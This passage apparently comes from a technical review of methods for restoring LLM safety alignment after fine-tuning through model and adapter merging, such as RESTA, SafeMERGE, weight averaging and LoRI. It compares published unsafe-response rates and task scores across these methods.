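*A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) makes a similar assumption about the inputs, studying linear classifiers whose fine-tuning examples are nearly orthogonal to one another and to the pretraining examples. It proves that the merged model keeps a positive margin on every task, so the correct class still scores highest. A small positive margin is enough for a correct classification, but a weakened safety update in a language model must still be strong enough to overcome the model's tendency to answer.

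A task update elsewhere in the network can interfere with the safety adapter by changing x. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a LoRA update is zero on every parameter the adapter does not cover, so an attention adapter and an up-projection adapter have no weights in common. But if the attention adapter shifts x by δ, the safety adapter's reading changes by a_s·δ. If a_s·δ is −4, a reading of 5 on a harmful request drops to 1.

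Task updates to the gate and down projections can also change the effect of a safety adapter confined to the up projection, because the adapter's output passes through both. An update to the gate changes how much of each entry of b_s gets through, and an update to the down projection changes the direction of the result in the residual stream.

### RESTA

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced RESTA, the repair that adds a safety vector to a fine-tuned model. They assume that fine-tuning adds a useful task update and removes some multiple λ of a safety vector δ:

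W_tuned = W_aligned + Δ_task − λδ

Adding γδ changes the last term to −(λ − γ)δ. If fine-tuning removed 0.3δ and the developer adds 0.5δ, the model ends up with 0.2δ more than it had originally. They estimated δ as the difference between the aligned model and a copy that had lost its safety training, to keep helpfulness training out of δ.

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one each on Chinese instructions, Hindi instructions, English instructions, programming and mathematics, and used γ = 0.5 for all of them. The table shows the average rate of responses that GPT-4 judged unsafe across the five models, before and after the repair.

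| Test | Original model | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 2.2% | 33.6 → 13.2% | 22.2 → 4.7% |
| HarmfulQA | 1.5% | 18.2 → 5.9% | 10.6 → 1.5% |
| AdversarialQA | 1.5% | 29.7 → 10.3% | 12.0 → 2.6% |
| DangerousQA | 1.5% | 7.8 → 2.5% | 4.8 → 0.7% |

The other three tests are better evidence than CatQA, because 100 of CatQA's questions were used to build the vector. The repair worked less well in other languages. On the Chinese version of CatQA, it cut the average unsafe rate of two LoRA models only from 55 to 38 per cent.

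Performance on the new skills fell only slightly. The largest drop was 1.2 points, or two problems, in programming. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test over-refusal, but Han and Takahashi later found no increase in it when they applied RESTA to small Llama models.

### SafeMERGE

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, merge a safety adapter only into matrices where fine-tuning appears to have damaged safety. They identify these with Safe LoRA's cosine-similarity test. If a task update Δ_f scores below the threshold, the program replaces it with

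αΔ_f + (1 − α)Δ_s

where Δ_s is the safety adapter's update to the same matrix. Other matrices keep their task updates unchanged. Safe LoRA only alters the task update, whereas SafeMERGE also brings in new safety training.

Both adapters have rank 8 and cover only the query and value matrices in attention, so the method was not tested on MLP adapters. At the best thresholds, between 0.65 and 0.75, it merged 28 of 64 matrices in Llama-2, 29 of 64 in Llama-3.1 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. For Llama-2, α was 0.8, so the merged model received a fifth of the safety update in fewer than half of the matrices.

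The table shows unsafe rates on the DirectHarm benchmark and scores on the new task, in per cent. PubMedQA is a set of biomedical questions.

| Model and task | Unsafe, original | Unsafe, fine-tuned → merged | Task score, fine-tuned → merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 5.0 | 27.8 → 7.5 | 27.4 → 27.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, PubMedQA | 5.0 | 12.5 → 8.1 | 72.6 → 72.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 11.3 | 28.3 → 8.8 | 78.2 → 78.5 |
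| Llama-3.1-8B, PubMedQA | 11.3 | 23.5 → 9.1 | 78.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 18.2 | 25.3 → 8.2 | 70.1 → 72.9 |
| Qwen-2-7B, PubMedQA | 18.2 | 26.0 → 8.5 | 79.6 → 80.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 14.2 | 22.1 → 10.1 | 77.0 → 78.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, PubMedQA | 14.2 | 20.2 → 11.1 | 78.8 → 79.5 |

Scores for instruction following and general knowledge changed by half a point or less. Llama-2's knowledge score means little because it was already at the level of guessing.

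Six of the eight merged models were safer than the original aligned model, so the safety adapter must have contributed something new. It is unclear how much, because the merge also shrinks the task update by 20 or 30 per cent in the selected matrices. Lee and colleagues found that shrinking alone can restore many refusals. Djuhera and colleagues do not report results for shrinking the same updates without adding the safety adapter.

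They tuned the settings on the test benchmarks, but a check on Llama-3.1 with separate tuning and test prompts gave nearly the same threshold. They did not measure over-refusal, a serious omission because Chhabra and colleagues found a 15-point rise in false refusals with SafeMERGE on other models.

Djuhera and colleagues also re-ran RESTA and got much worse results than Bhardwaj and colleagues had reported. It lowered Llama-2's PubMedQA score from 72.6 to 57.1 and Qwen-2.5's GSM8K score from 77.0 to 56.3, close to both models' scores before fine-tuning. This is surprising, because adding a safety vector leaves the task update in place. Djuhera and colleagues built their vector from different data than Bhardwaj and colleagues used, so it may have been larger or overlapped more with the task updates.

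Other studies that merged safety and domain training also report little loss of capability. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) reports that merging the two kinds of update in medical and financial Llama-3 models made them much safer, with little or no loss on domain tests. Shin and Hwang report that their layer swaps preserved the language models' performance on general benchmarks.

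### Averaging whole models

Averaging a fine-tuned model with the aligned model from which it came adds no safety update:

(W₀ + Δ + W₀)/2 = W₀ + Δ/2

Averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning simply halves the task update. Farn, Su and colleagues (2025) proposed this type of merge in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, and Djuhera and colleagues tested a version of it. For Llama-3.1 trained on mathematics, the merge cut the unsafe rate from 28.3 to 13.5 per cent, while accuracy fell from 78.2 to 77.1 per cent. For Qwen-2.5, the unsafe rate fell only from 22.1 to 17.7 per cent, and accuracy fell from 77.0 to 65.7 per cent.

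Averaging an aligned model with its pretrained version weakens the alignment change. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) did this with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As the share of pretrained weights rose, scores on a toxicity test fell to about the pretrained models' level. The test measures toxic text, so it doesn't show how many refusals remained.

Choudhary and colleagues measured refusals directly. They trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to refuse jailbreak prompts and another to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm. They then merged the two with equal weighting, using a plain average, TIES and DARE-TIES. TIES drops the smallest weight changes and resolves conflicts where the two models' changes have opposite signs. DARE-TIES drops changes at random and enlarges the rest before resolving sign conflicts. In the table, the first figure is for a refusal model trained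 on about 262,000 examples and the second is for one trained on 9,000. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered | Harm levels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal model | 88.0 / 77.0 | 73.8 / 69.1 | 0.8 / 0.4 |
| Harm-level model | 0.8 | 100 | 77.0 |
| Plain average | 81.1 / 58.8 | 81.0 / 81.9 | 12.7 / 10.5 |
| TIES | 82.2 / 69.2 | 74.3 / 79.1 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
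| DARE-TIES | 85.3 / 29.2 | 72.9 / 92.4 | 0.8 / 20.0 |

The plain average halved the refusal update but kept most of the refusals when that update was large, and fewer when there had been less refusal training. A threshold would produce this pattern, but the second refusal model was also weaker before the merge, as Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge. Averaging also reduced over-refusal, from 26 to 19 per cent of harmless prompts in the larger run.

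The ability to judge harm levels collapsed in every merge, even though the two updates in the larger run were almost at right angles (cosine similarity 0.011). The refusal update was four to five times as large as the other in each layer, and under TIES and DARE-TIES it determined the sign in 73.5 per cent of the cases where the two disagreed. Updates at right angles can therefore still interfere, especially when one is much larger. Choudhary and colleagues did not test mathematics, coding or general knowledge.

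### Merging a safety adapter with three task adapters

Zhang, You and colleagues merged LoRA adapters for safety, language understanding, mathematics and programming. Each adapter had rank 32 and covered all the attention and MLP matrices. The researchers compared ordinary LoRA with two versions of LoRI, a sparse one and a dense one in which training can change all of B. The table gives refusal rates on harmful requests for the safety adapter alone and for all four adapters merged, either by their products or by their factors.

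| Base model and adapter | Safety adapter alone | Products merged | Factors merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary LoRA | 91.6% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, dense LoRI | 92.8% | 86.6% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, sparse LoRI | 93.8% | 84.7% | 78.8% |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary LoRA | 91.9% | 75.6% | 76.6% |
| Mistral-7B, dense LoRI | 94.7% | 83.8% | 79.7% |
| Mistral-7B, sparse LoRI | 95.9% | 79.4% | 83.1% |

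Every merge reduced refusals, by 6 to 17 points. Zhang, You and colleagues gave each adapter a weight of 0.4, or 0.3 for sparse LoRI. A true average would have given each a weight of 0.25, and might have reduced refusals more.

Merging factors was worse than merging products in all three Llama cases but in only one of the three Mistral cases. With four adapters, merging factors adds twelve cross terms. As printed, the formula also multiplies each adapter's own product by 0.4² = 0.16 instead of 0.4. Unless the code corrects for this, the lower refusal rates may come from a weaker safety update as well as from the cross terms.

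Zhang, You and colleagues attribute LoRI's advantage to its random A matrices, which make different adapters nearly orthogonal. But near-orthogonality does not keep the mathematics adapter inactive on harmful requests, because its input direction is random rather than chosen to exclude them. LoRI's better results may have another cause, such as its smaller number of trainable weights.

Merging the products of ordinary LoRA adapters on Llama-3 also damaged other abilities. The share of programming problems solved at the first attempt fell from 34.7 to 13.0 per cent, and mathematics accuracy fell from 64.4 to 57.8 per cent. The safety adapter probably did not cause these drops, because merging only the three task adapters gave 13.0 and 54.5 per cent. With dense LoRI, the four-adapter merge reduced the programming score only from 43.2 to 40.5 per cent, but mathematics accuracy fell from 63.2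 to 55.8 per cent.

### Merge rules that discard parts of an update

Rules that delete individual weights are poorly suited to a rank-one adapter because they can raise its rank. For example, setting one entry to zero in the rank-one matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) gives a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), which has rank two. *Saliency-Aware Model Merging* (2026) instead deletes whole rank-one parts of each LoRA update, so it would either keep or remove all of a rank-one safety adapter's update to each matrix.

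*Not All Ranks Are Equal* (Amballa, Saidutta and colleagues, 2026) scores every rank-one part by its usefulness to its own task and its interference with other tasks, then keeps the highest-scoring parts up to a limit for the whole model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's smallest adapter has 16 such parts, while three rank-32 task adapters on all seven matrices of the same 48-layer model together have 32,256. The score uses only the weights, so it cannot measure how much a part contributes to refusals. A developer could protect the 16 safety parts by exempting them from the limit, since they are only 0.05 per cent of the total.
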